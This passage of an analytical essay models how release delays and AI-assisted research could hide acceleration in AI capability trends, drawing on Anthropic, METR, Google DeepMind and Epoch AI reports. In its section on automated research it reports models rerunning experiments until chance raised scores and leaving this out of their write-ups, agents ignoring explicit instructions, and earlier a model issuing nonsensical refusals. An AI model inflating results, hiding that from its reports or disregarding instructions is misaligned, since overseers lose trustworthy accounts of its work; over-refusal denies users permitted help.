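| | | Secrets would leak anyway | 3 |

The counts don't measure how strong each reason is, and the participants weren't a random sample. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, and 25 agreed. One person sorted the answers into categories. The interviews took place in August and September 2025, before the restricted releases of 2026.

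A company may delay a release to keep its chips for research. One participant estimated that $100,000 of computing could do research worth $1 million in salaries. If so, a company loses money by renting those chips to customers for less than their research value. But a startup founder pointed out that AI companies have to raise about another $20 billion every year, and that investors want to see revenue grow. Both arguments can be right at different times, because a company would delay a launch when it is short of chips and hurry one when it is short of cash. Delays driven by these pressures should therefore rise and fall rather than keep growing.

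Anthropic launched Fable 5 at less than half the price of Mythos Preview, even though it didn't know whether it would have enough capacity. Because of that uncertainty, it offered the model to subscribers at no extra cost for only two weeks and planned to charge them for usage after that. Overly strict safeguards also pushed some users toward a rival. thezvi quotes Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis as saying that several heavy users there tried OpenAI's coding tool after getting nonsensical refusals from Fable 5, and came to prefer it to Opus 4.8.

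In June 2026 the US government took one model off the market and slowed the release of another. Participants had thought a government might do the opposite and stop companies from keeping powerful models to themselves.

Fear of misuse led companies to restrict access to models rather than keep them entirely internal. Delaney and Acharya had suggested using the time before a public launch as an "adaptation buffer", in which defenders could find and fix software flaws before attackers got the same tools. Anthropic and Google each gave their models to cyber defenders first, and in both cases general customers got comparable capabilities within about two months. These delays produce a flat stretch on the public chart followed by a jump. They affect the long-run slope only if each new generation takes longer to make safe than the one before.

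A company can sell a model while holding back the skills that would help rivals most, which makes the competitive motive harder to see in its release dates. Fable 5's safeguards cover attempts to copy the model by training on its output and, according to thezvi, some advanced machine learning work. At first, Anthropic did not tell people building their own AI models that it was altering the model's answers to them. It dropped the practice within 48 hours after complaints. A general capability index gives little weight to machine learning work, so the gap between internal and public models could stay small on the index while growing in AI research, the skill that most affects how quickly a company can build its next model.

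## Internal models that speed up their successors

A company can benefit from a model without releasing it. Its researchers can use the newest model to write code and run experiments, and if they get more done, the next model arrives sooner. This effect, called research feedback, steepens the internal trend. The public trend then has the wrong slope even if the release delay never changes. If companies also become more secretive, the public trend could miss a speed-up entirely.

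### How the loop works

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes the work behind a new model. Researchers design an improvement, write tests to judge it, build the software to try it at scale, look for bugs and unsafe behavior, and add the ideas that worked to the main training run. A failure at any stage can hold up the rest.

By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organization was running coding agents (models that write and run code on their own) for 3.1 eight-hour workdays per workday of human labor. Researchers were each running more experiments than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, although the company's computing power had also grown a lot. People still made the main decisions, and high-level planning was a tiny share of what the agents produced. On tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, over half of the agents' successes needed at least one human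 intervention.

Each generation of models is better at speeding up the development of the next. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which Claude speeds up the code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Models have also begun to train other models. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the later training of the smaller Luna model from a fairly vague prompt.

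Let b be the slope that a company would achieve without AI help, and let m be the factor by which its internal models speed up progress. Better models help more, so m depends on the internal frontier F:

F′(t) = b · m(F(t))

If m is 1, the internal models don't speed up their successors. If m is 1.5 and stays there, the line is 50% steeper but still straight. The line bends only while m is rising.

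Suppose b is 12 index points per year and m rises evenly from 1 to 2 as the frontier gains 20 points. Those 20 points would take 20 months without feedback and 14 months with it. If m keeps rising at the same rate per point, the next 20 points would take 8 months.

### Feedback with a constant delay

Suppose the internal slope has been 1 point per month and then rises evenly to 2 points per month over a year, and companies release every model three months after first using it.

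| Month | Internal slope (points per month) | Public slope (points per month) | Hidden gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.0 points |
| 3 | 1.25 | 1.00 | 3.4 points |
| 6 | 1.50 | 1.25 | 4.1 points |
| 9 | 1.75 | 1.50 | 4.9 points |
| 12 | 2.00 | 1.75 | 5.6 points |

At the end of the year, the public slope is 1.75, one-eighth lower than the internal slope. The hidden gap has grown from 3 points to 5.6, even though the delay is still three months, because the internal frontier now gains more points in that time. Over the year, the internal frontier gains 18 points and the public frontier gains 15.4.

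The public chart still contains correct information about the feedback. With a constant lag, F(t − L) is the public frontier P(t), so

P′(t) = b · m(F(t − L)) = b · m(P(t))

The public frontier follows the same equation as the internal one, so an analyst can work out how much a model of each capability level speeds up research by comparing the public slope at different levels. But the analyst can't tell from the best public model how fast research is going today, because the company is already using a better one internally. In month 12, the best public model speeds up research by a factor of 1.75, and the internal one by a factor of 2.

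### When a growing delay hides the speed-up

If the lag also grows, the public slope is b · m · (1 − L′), where m is the speed-up of L months ago. The public line keeps its old slope b if 1 − L′ equals 1/m, which means that

L′ = 1 − 1/m

| Speed-up m | Growth of the lag that hides it | Growth of the hidden gap if b is 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.1 months per year | 1.2 points per year |
| 1.25 | 2.4 months per year | 3 points per year |
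| 1.5 | 4 months per year | 6 points per year |
| 2 | 6 months per year | 12 points per year |
| 4 | 9 months per year | 36 points per year |

A company that doubles its pace of internal progress can hide this from the public trend only by lengthening its release lag by six months every year. If the lag is three months when the doubling is about to show in public models, keeping the public line straight for two more years would require a lag of 15 months. Over those two years, the gap between the company's internal and public models would grow from 6 points on the ECI to 30. A 30-point gap is one and a half times the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

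A release lag is unlikely to hide the whole speed-up by accident, because the lag has to grow at the right rate, and that rate has to increase whenever m does. Safety work that takes longer for stronger models would hide only part of the speed-up. A leader that releases just enough to stay ahead of its rivals could hide all of it, but only while its lead lasts. If a competitor with equally good models releases them on schedule, the public trend line bends upward.

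The known release dates make it unlikely that a growing lag between first use and release has hidden a doubling for years, but it could have hidden one recently. OpenAI used GPT-4 for six months before releasing it in March 2023. If that lag had grown by six months a year, it would have reached 27 months by September 2026. OpenAI would then have had GPT-6 Astra in June 2024, three months before it released o1, which is hard to believe. But if the lag grew at that rate only from April 2026, starting from the 42 days for Mythos Preview, OpenAI would have first used Astra around 10 May. Its published dates don't exclude this, because they show only that it had Astra by 1 August.

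The public line hasn't stayed straight in any case. Bogaart and colleagues note that Claude Fable 5.2's record score in November 2026 was above what the trend for reasoning models before Astra would have predicted. Partial concealment remains possible. If the public slope is r times b, the true speed-up is

m = r / (1 − L′)

For example, if the public slope rises by half while the lag grows by three months a year, the pace inside the companies has doubled.

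Evidence of a hidden speed-up would have to come from something other than an ordinary launch, such as a company announcing a result that no public model could produce, releasing a model far above the trend when a rival catches up, or disclosing the hidden model itself. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (August 2026) reported that Anthropic's latest risk report described an internal model that seemed more powerful than Mythos.

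Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on the AECI, about a month of progress, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). He suspects that the score understates the model's abilities, because Anthropic may not have bothered to give it general skills that its own researchers don't need. He saw a big jump on a test of how well models can substitute for those researchers. If he is right, m can rise sharply while the gap on a general index stays small.

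### Productivity and progress

AI companies report productivity gains much larger than any likely value of m. For the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic asked technical staff how much more productive they were with the model than with no AI. The answers varied widely, with a geometric mean of about 4x. Yet Anthropic estimated that its overall progress was less than twice as fast.

One reason for the difference is that researchers have to test promising ideas at scale, and working faster doesn't give them more chips. Another is that improvements get harder to find as research advances, so Anthropic expects that doubling the staff, or what each person produces, would fall far short of doubling the pace of progress. It estimated that doubling the pace would take a productivity gain of around 40-fold, roughly ten times the one it observed.

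In the first weeks of internal use, Anthropic staff credited Mythos Preview with several major research contributions of its own. When Anthropic checked these claims, they also proved overstated. The contributions were real but smaller or different than staff had thought. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that the survey result is hard to interpret. It could mean that staff would have taken four times as long to do the same tasks without AI, or that AI is as useful as having everyone work four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. Redwood calls the second quantity serial labor acceleration and guesses that its true value was about 1.55.

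In a survey of AI use in May 2026, METR (2026) distinguished the speed of work from its value. The two differ because people choose different tasks when they have AI. Staff may quickly finish many tasks that they would otherwise have skipped as not worth the time. These tasks inflate measures of speed but add little value.

Redwood converts the acceleration of labor into progress in two steps. If the computing power for experiments stays the same,

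speed of AI research = (labor acceleration)^0.55

About two-thirds of AI progress comes from research and one-third from larger training runs, which faster staff don't affect, so

m = 2/3 × (speed of AI research) + 1/3

| Labor acceleration | Speed of AI research | Overall progress (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.55 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 2.8 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| 5.3 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| 40 | 7.6 | 5.4 |

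By this formula, progress doubles when labor accelerates by a factor of 5.3, far below Anthropic's figure of 40. The exponent is a guess, and Redwood Research also considers 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. With those exponents, a labor acceleration of 4 gives an m of 1.3 or 2.1. The exponent would have to be about 0.25, slightly below that range, for a 40-fold acceleration to only double progress. Redwood itself raises the possibility that survey respondents reported a general impression rather than labor acceleration, in which case the two estimates could still be compatible.

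Thomas Kwa of METR reached a similar range from a different starting point. Anthropic had reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2024. Kwa (2026) assumed that coding used to take half of a researcher's time and that AI doesn't speed up the other half. In a standard economic model, a researcher's output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or 2.8. With Redwood's exponent, AI research goes 1.8 times as fast. Kwa's calculation ends there, but if a third of progress comes from larger training runs, m is 1.5.

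Anthropic says that human review of code has already become a bottleneck, and mentions Amdahl's law, the rule from computing that the parts of a process that haven't sped up limit the whole. But Kwa points out that if coding and the other half of the job had to grow in fixed proportion, engineers could never have produced more than twice as much code. The eightfold rise therefore suggests that researchers can get further with more code even if the rest of their work doesn't speed up.

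That argument fails if much of the new code is useless or padded. In an earlier METR experiment, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Adjusting for the middle of that range lowers the estimate of a researcher's output from 2.8 to about 2. Kwa settles on 2.5 and notes that others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

Surveys and lines of code are both poor measures of m. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that a staff survey in it provided little evidence about risk because of its small sample, its coarse questions and how Anthropic framed them. METR also criticized Anthropic for overlooking that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August, Anthropic believed AI had made its research significantly faster,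 but not yet twice as fast.

If m is between 1.2 and 1.8, the lag would have to grow by two to five months a year to keep the public line straight. The speed-up m compares progress with a world without AI help, while a slope ratio compares it with an earlier period in which models already helped. An m in this range therefore doesn't imply that the internal slope recently rose by 20% to 80%. For example, a rise in m from 1.2 to 1.8 would raise the slope by 50%.

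### Why a measured slope is out of date

A model can't affect the measured slope until the company has used it to build another model. The slope up to Mythos Preview, Anthropic points out, reflects whatever help earlier models gave in building it. In a note from July 2026, METR (2026) calls acceleration in capabilities "intrinsically a lagging metric" for the same reason. If it takes τ months for a model's help to show up in a finished successor, the equations become

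F′(t) = b · m(F(t − τ))

P′(t) = b · m(F(t − L − τ))

The public trend therefore reflects an internal model's help only after the successor's development time plus the release delay. Suppose researchers get model A on 1 January and use it to build model B, which comes into internal use on 1 May and goes on sale on 1 August. A's help first appears in the internal trend after four months and in the public trend after seven, when the researchers have already had B for three months.

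Anthropic used this point to argue that the steeper slope was not a sign of danger from Mythos Preview, since even if AI had caused the steepening, older models would have been responsible. Redwood Research thinks the opposite follows, because if weaker models had already sped up research a lot, a stronger one should speed it up even more. The equation supports Redwood's view as long as m rises with capability, because the slope should then be steeper after Mythos Preview than before it.

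Anthropic found that the abilities of Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, in automated AI research were "on the expected trendline of improvement". This first check is weak evidence about whether Mythos Preview sped up work on its successor. Staff began using Mythos Preview only in late February, when much of the work on Mythos 5, which came out in June, may already have been finished.

Anthropic also treats the slope as a way to rule out feedback, reasoning that if general capabilities aren't accelerating, AI can't be accelerating them. This works only if b is constant. Suppose improvements become harder to find, so that b falls by a third while m rises from 1 to 1.5. The internal line stays straight, even though progress would now be a third slower without the models' help.

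### If computing power sets the pace

Feedback matters much less if chips rather than researchers limit progress. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that the time horizon depends on A × C, where C is the computing power that goes into training and A measures how efficiently algorithms use it. Algorithms improve according to an equation from the economics of innovation:

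dA/dt ∝ A^(1 − β) · E^λ

E is the computing power for experiments, λ describes how much additional experiments help, and β describes how much harder ideas become to find as algorithms improve. In the long run, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. Computing power and time horizons both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, so their growth rates must be proportional. If companies expand computing power half as fast as before, time horizons also grow half as fast.

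Whitfill and colleagues checked part of the theory on two families of open-weight models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Each family contains models of different sizes trained with the same methods. On logarithmic axes, time horizons rose with training compute in a nearly straight line, as the theory predicts, with some flattening among the largest models. They then applied the theory to OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows after about 2028. Under those projections, the time horizon reaches one month of human work in 2033 instead of 2029.

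This model can't show that feedback is weak, because its equation for A leaves out researchers, both human and artificial. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that the model applies only while labor isn't the constraint. In an appendix, they add human researchers, whose number at OpenAI grows by a factor of 1.6 per year. Halving the growth of computing power then lowers the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%.

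The appendix's values can also be used to estimate the effect of AI researchers. If AI doubles the effective amount of research labor every year, on top of hiring, while computing power grows four- to fivefold per year, the time horizon grows about a fifth faster. The effect lasts only while AI keeps adding labor at that rate. If AI doubles research labor once and then stops, algorithms improve faster for a while, but ideas become harder to find. The trend then returns to its old slope within months or a few years, at a permanently higher level.

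In the simpler equation F′ = b · m, by contrast, a one-time doubling of m permanently steepens the line. Which equation is closer to the truth depends on how quickly ideas become harder to find, which neither equation can determine. A forecaster who treats a recent burst of progress as the new permanent slope implicitly assumes that ideas don't become harder to find.

Faster growth in computing power can also be mistaken for research feedback. According to Kwa, computing power triples every year. By Redwood's exponents, that increases research input about 1.6-fold a year without any help from AI. Bogaart and colleagues report that quarterly additions to the world's AI computing capacity have grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024. If that growth has been steady, computing power alone should have produced a fairly straight trend, and a sharp upward bend needs another explanation. But worldwide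 capacity is a poor measure of how much computing power the leading companies use for research, since much of that capacity serves customers.

### Can models do the research alone?

How far m can rise depends on whether models can come up with research ideas as well as carry them out. Epoch AI tested this by asking models to invent a method for the later stages of training (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Human researchers had recently published a successful one, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. Epoch AI chose models that had never seen the SDPO paper, gave each one 3,000 hours of AI chip time and cut off internet access.

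Neither model came close to matching SDPO's improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of it on a generous count, apparently by copying older methods. Its method also made training much slower, and Owen and Bye credit it with 15% after adjusting for this. Claude Fable 5's method didn't improve performance. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, although their transcripts show that they recognized this would inflate the results. Fable 5's write-up barely mentioned the reruns, and Sol's left them out.

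Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the paper in training. Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding SDPO. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it but gave up after several failed experiments. Neither model fully matched the human result, so implementing a known idea was difficult, as well as finding a new one.

The experiment covers a single research problem, and other attempts have had mixed results. *When AI builds itself*, from Anthropic, describes a safety problem on which two human researchers closed 23% of the gap between a weak baseline and the best possible result in about a week. Claude agents closed 97%, using 800 combined hours of work and about $18,000 of computing power. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*,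 from AI as Normal Technology, describes a test without such a clear score. Agents worked on the research questions of unpublished papers, and the papers' authors judged the results. The agents ignored explicit instructions about how long to explore and how often to seek reviews.

Models that can't do research alone can still raise m by writing code and running experiments faster. But if choosing ideas and checking results take a fifth of a researcher's time and AI doesn't speed them up, Amdahl's law limits the acceleration of labor to a factor of 5, even if all other work becomes instant. Under Redwood's formula, that limit corresponds to an m of just under 2. Inflated results like those in Epoch AI's test lower the limit further, because people have to spend more time checking.

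## What trends measured inside the companies show

Since April 2026, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published a trend based on their own test results, and METR has spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data, including scores for unreleased models. Anthropic's rate of progress roughly doubled around the end of 2025, while Google DeepMind reported a straight-line trend.

A company can score its models on private tests and still plot each one by its release date. Such an index contains more information than a public one, but it is just as delayed.

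### Anthropic's index

Anthropic introduced the AECI in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic applied Epoch AI's method to about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. Few models and benchmarks appear in both the public and the private data, so the two datasets are only weakly linked, and a score of 160 on the AECI doesn't mean the same as 160 on the ECI. Slope ratios are easier to compare, because the units cancel if one scale is just a stretched or shifted version of the other.

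Anthropic looked for a change of pace using only its own models. It kept each model's best-scoring setting, dropped models that hadn't set a company record, and fitted one straight line before a turning point and another after it. It tried each of the three models before Mythos Preview as the turning point, and the slope ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3.

The ratio varies so much because almost all the evidence for a bend came from one model. The earlier slope was about 15.5 points per year with the turning point at Opus 4.5 and 15.7 with it at Opus 4.6, so Opus 4.6 lay close to the old line. Only Mythos Preview was well above it, and its jump gives a steeper slope when measured over the two months from Opus 4.6 than over the four from Opus 4.5.

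Mythos Preview's score was also unusually uncertain, because most of the benchmarks were too easy to measure such a strong model precisely. Anthropic recalculated the scores 100 times, each time using a random 80% of the benchmarks, and got wide error bars. The bend still appeared when Anthropic left out families of benchmarks or groups of models, but its size varied a lot with the data and the method. Anthropic was most worried about the choice of benchmarks, since a different reasonable set could have raised or lowered Mythos Preview's score.

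In another check, Anthropic repeated the calculation as of each earlier release date, using only the data available then, to see whether every new model had looked like a break in the trend when it was new. Anthropic described this check in terms of release dates and chose the turning points from the models before its "latest release", so the April AECI was probably an internal index of released models, with the release delay still in it. On that dating, Mythos Preview would appear at 7 April, although staff had used a version since 24 February.

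Anthropic gave four reasons for thinking that AI had not doubled the company's pace. Three concern the productivity survey, the delay before a model's help shows up in its successors, and early claims about Mythos Preview that turned out to be exaggerated. The fourth and most direct is that Anthropic interviewed the people behind the advances it could identify and concluded that the AI models of the time had not helped significantly. It acknowledged that this was the evidence it could least substantiate in public because the details were secret, though outside reviewers received more of them.

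### A threshold near two

The size of the ratio matters to Anthropic because its Responsible Scaling Policy ties the company's precautions to what its models can do. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarizes the version in force since July, under which Anthropic reaches a threshold when it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and automated research is a plausible cause. Cotra works at METR but had no part in its assessment of Anthropic and didn't see the unredacted version of that assessment.

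When METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it doubted the evidence from the staff survey but agreed, because of other, newer evidence, that the risk was very low. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no" and asked for measures that would give earlier warning.

By August, Anthropic was close to the threshold. The public version of its next risk report put the speed-up from AI below a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just under 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR used one of the private report's leading indicators to calculate that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

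METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but METR thinks they may already have crossed the early warning threshold. In the fall, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra believes it already has.

Estimates from Anthropic's later system cards were in the same range. Mowshowitz cites a speed-up of at least 1.5 from the card for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 from the card for a model in Anthropic's smaller Haiku line. None of these estimates is precise enough to establish whether Anthropic's speed-up is above or below 2.

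### METR's eleven weeks with Anthropic's data

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, interviewed around 15 employees and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Claude for free, mostly for data analysis. Anthropic also shared training metrics and forecasts of a future model's results. METR did not ask for or receive permission to try the unreleased models itself, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests for data.

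Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. This applies to well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and gradable answers. The team wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. Some METR staff had expected a much smaller speed-up. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt had predicted only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

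The main public evidence is the AECI. In METR's central analysis, it rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The lowest of Anthropic's three ratios from April is close to this, at 1.86, with the turning point at Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The slopes after the turning point are also similar. *dprkay's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread (dprkay, 2026), puts METR's at 29 points per year, and Anthropic had calculated 28.8. In April this slope depended on four months of data and one exceptional model, but by November it had lasted a year.

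The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR varied its method, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. According to Brinsa, the result depended on METR's assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

This assumption matters because the distance between two points on a capability scale depends only on the benchmarks between them. If an analyst assumes that the hardest benchmarks are further apart, the top of the scale might stretch by half. Recent models are all near the top, so their slope would also rise by half, even though no test result or date had changed. The bottom of METR's range is 1.1, which would mean almost no speed-up, so METR's judgment that the true figure is around 2 rests partly on evidence other than the AECI.

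When METR included models from other developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier progress may have been understated, or that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do. Anthropic may also have been relatively slow before late 2025, in which case a return to a normal pace would look like a speed-up.

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's assessment, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and indicate where its conclusions depended on the missing material. According to METR, Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing their contents.

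Readers can examine the AECI chart but little of the other evidence that persuaded METR. Mowshowitz points out that the analysis of what might slow Anthropic's research down is missing, and Cotra points out that METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the current speed-up are missing too. METR acknowledged that readers have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

Seeing the redacted material might not settle the matter. Much of it had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine it. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up the company's research, but that it was "hard to say exactly how much".

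### Which dates METR used

METR's chart includes four unreleased models. *Anthropic最强Model 4首次曝光！RSI狂飙2倍速* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, lists one from 2022 and three from 2026. The three are Model 2 (which Anthropic finished training in July), Model 3 (from August and September) and Model 4 (from September and October). Model 4 scored 178.6 on the AECI, higher than the released models Claude Opus 5.5 (174.5) and Claude Mythos 5.1 (172.5).

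These scores aren't comparable with those Anthropic published in the summer. Opus 5 scored 162.1 in July, and Opus 5.5 came out about two months later. A gain of 12 points in that time would be roughly 70 points per year, more than twice METR's slope, so Anthropic or METR has probably recalculated the scale.

An unreleased model has no launch date, so METR dated it by the day it became available to most Anthropic employees. Brinsa doesn't say whether METR dated released models the same way. If METR did, its line is a true internal trend with no release delay.

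If METR instead plotted released models at their launch dates, mixing those with Model 4's internal date would bias the slope. Suppose Anthropic typically released models six weeks after giving them to staff, as it did with Mythos Preview. The models at the start of the window would then be plotted six weeks late and Model 4 on time. Over a year, this would make the slope about 12% too high, and the corrected ratio would be 1.7 rather than 1.9.

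Even using release dates throughout would cause only modest errors over a window this long. If the measured ratio were 1.9, the true ratio would be 2.1 if the lag before release grew by a month between October 2025 and October 2026, or 1.75 if it shrank by a month. The ratio varies much more with the choice of scale, from 1.1 to 2.9.

METR's chart also shows roughly how far released models were behind unreleased ones. Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 have the same dates as two released models, so dprkay infers that each pair came from the same pretrained model. The unreleased model in each pair was ahead by 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at the new slope. Model 4 was 4.1 points ahead of Opus 5.5, or about seven weeks. Brinton's average of 5 points for February to September comes to nine weeks.

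These three figures make a large change in the lag unlikely, but they don't establish whether it was growing, because they come from different moments in a frontier that rises in steps. A lag that went from three weeks to nine over a year would make the public slope about 12% too low. If Anthropic's pace had doubled that year, the public slope would have stayed the same only if the lag had grown by six months.

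### How much of the speed-up came from AI

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. METR guesses, with great uncertainty, that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. Anthropic's own staff had no consensus. If METR's guess is right and the slope ratio is 1.9, Anthropic would have been progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before without the additional help from AI.

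This is closer to Anthropic's view in April than it seems. METR thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in the speed-up in late 2025, when Anthropic was working on the advances behind Mythos Preview. Human research could have started the speed-up and AI could have kept it going, but the evidence that AI did so is mostly redacted.

The interviews offer some support for both causes. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now tried far more ideas. Another thought the biggest reason for the speed-up was hiring. In informal Slack polls, staff voted with emoji on how much faster the best internal model made them at their own work. The average in October was about 12 times, which METR treats as very loose evidence.

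Cotra follows steps much like Redwood Research's to calculate how much labor would have to speed up to double overall progress. Algorithms would have to improve about two to three times as fast. If chips and labor matter equally, labor would have to speed up by the square of that number, or four to nine times. After allowing for ideas becoming harder to find, Cotra estimates a labor speed-up of around 10 times, which she finds surprisingly close to the answers from the Slack polls. The agreement is encouraging but weak, since both numbers are rough and a slightly different assumption about chips would change hers considerably.

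nostalgebraist, who dates OpenAI's speed-up to 2024 and Anthropic's to late 2025, has a rival explanation. Nobody credited AI coding agents for the first speed-up, because they weren't good enough yet. Anthropic may simply have got the benefit of large-scale reinforcement learning a year and a half after OpenAI did.

The faster pace has lasted, but so did OpenAI's, so its persistence doesn't distinguish the explanations. A further increase in slope would be evidence for AI as the cause, since better models should speed up research more, whereas a one-time change in training methods should produce only one bend. The public chart's line after October 2025 fits both explanations, though METR's redacted evidence may already favor one.

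### Google DeepMind's straight line

Google reached the opposite conclusion in its October 2026 safety report on Gemini 4 Argon. Its first finding about AI research was "no significant end-to-end acceleration". The evidence includes the Gemini Capability Index (GCI), which combines the results of 123 models on 92 benchmarks and had risen steadily by about 0.1 points a month.

That number can't be compared with Anthropic's. On Epoch AI's index, Google's best released model rose more than 9 points in under eight months, from 144.6 in March 2025 to 154 in November. The GCI would have risen by less than 1 point in that time, so a GCI point must be much larger than a point on Epoch's index. Only the shapes of the two trends can be compared, and they differ because the AECI trend bends while the GCI trend is a straight line.

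It is unclear whether the GCI dates models by release or by internal use. If it uses release dates, a growing lag between internal use and release could have hidden some acceleration. To hide a doubling of the pace, the lag would have to grow by six months a year, which is hard to reconcile with Google announcing Gemini 4 Carbon two weeks after Argon. A 20% speed-up would be hidden if the lag grew by only two months a year, and Google's release dates don't rule that out.

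Argon scored above the trend. Decrypt reported in October 2026, in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*, that Google credited this to more computing power and to investment in its organization. AI already wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The safety report also found that AI was automating some parts of research, but that humans remained involved.

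In April, Anthropic also had one model above an otherwise straight trend, and it attributed the difference to something other than AI. Later models stayed on the steeper line. Argon could be the start of a similar bend at Google or a single good result.

Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind sounded less cautious a few weeks later. In an interview published on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*. He may have been thinking of models that came after the October report, beginning with Carbon. AI could also contribute a lot to research while the trend stays straight, if progress is otherwise getting harder. Kavukcuoglu's remark includes no measured slope, so it is weaker evidence about the pace of progress than the GCI, though it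 is more recent.

### What the public trends showed

In public data, the ECI's slope nearly doubled in April 2024. Epoch AI found a smaller acceleration in METR's time horizons, which rose 40% faster from October 2024. In Epoch AI's comparison of curves, only the ECI, the time horizons and an index of math tests sped up. On these three measures, reasoning models made a one-time jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

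An index from the fourth benchmark, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. The benchmark gives models five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that companies haven't focused their training on such conditions. WeirdML V2 also had only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, so the index could have missed an acceleration.

| Series | Models in the trend | How it dates models | Slope ratio |
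|---|---|---|---|
| AECI, Anthropic, April 2026 | Anthropic's released models | Probably by release | 1.86 to 4.3, depending on the turning point |
| AECI, METR, November 2026 | Anthropic's released and unreleased models | By availability to most staff, at least for unreleased models | 1.9 from October 2025 |
| The same, with other developers | Models from all developers | Unclear | 1.4 |
| GCI, Google, October 2026 | 123 models | Unclear | No significant change |
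| ECI, Epoch AI | Released models from all developers | By release | 1.9 from April 2024 |
| Time horizon, Epoch AI | Released models from all developers | By release | 1.4 from October 2024 |
| WeirdML V2 index, Epoch AI | Released models from all developers | By release | No change found |

Anthropic's internal data can be used to check how accurately public charts showed the second bend, in late 2025, but not the 2024 bend, because Anthropic didn't speed up in 2024.

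Public data did show that one, and at about the right size. nostalgebraist finds it in Anthropic's scores on the ordinary ECI, without using the AECI or any internal models. Mowshowitz says adding the latest internal models raised the estimated ratio from about 1.7 to about 1.9. That difference is far smaller than the uncertainty in either estimate, and part of it could come from mixing two kinds of dates.

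The internal models continued the steeper climb, which made a lasting change of slope more plausible than a single jump at Mythos Preview. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, goes too far in arguing that the acceleration is visible only when the internal models are included.

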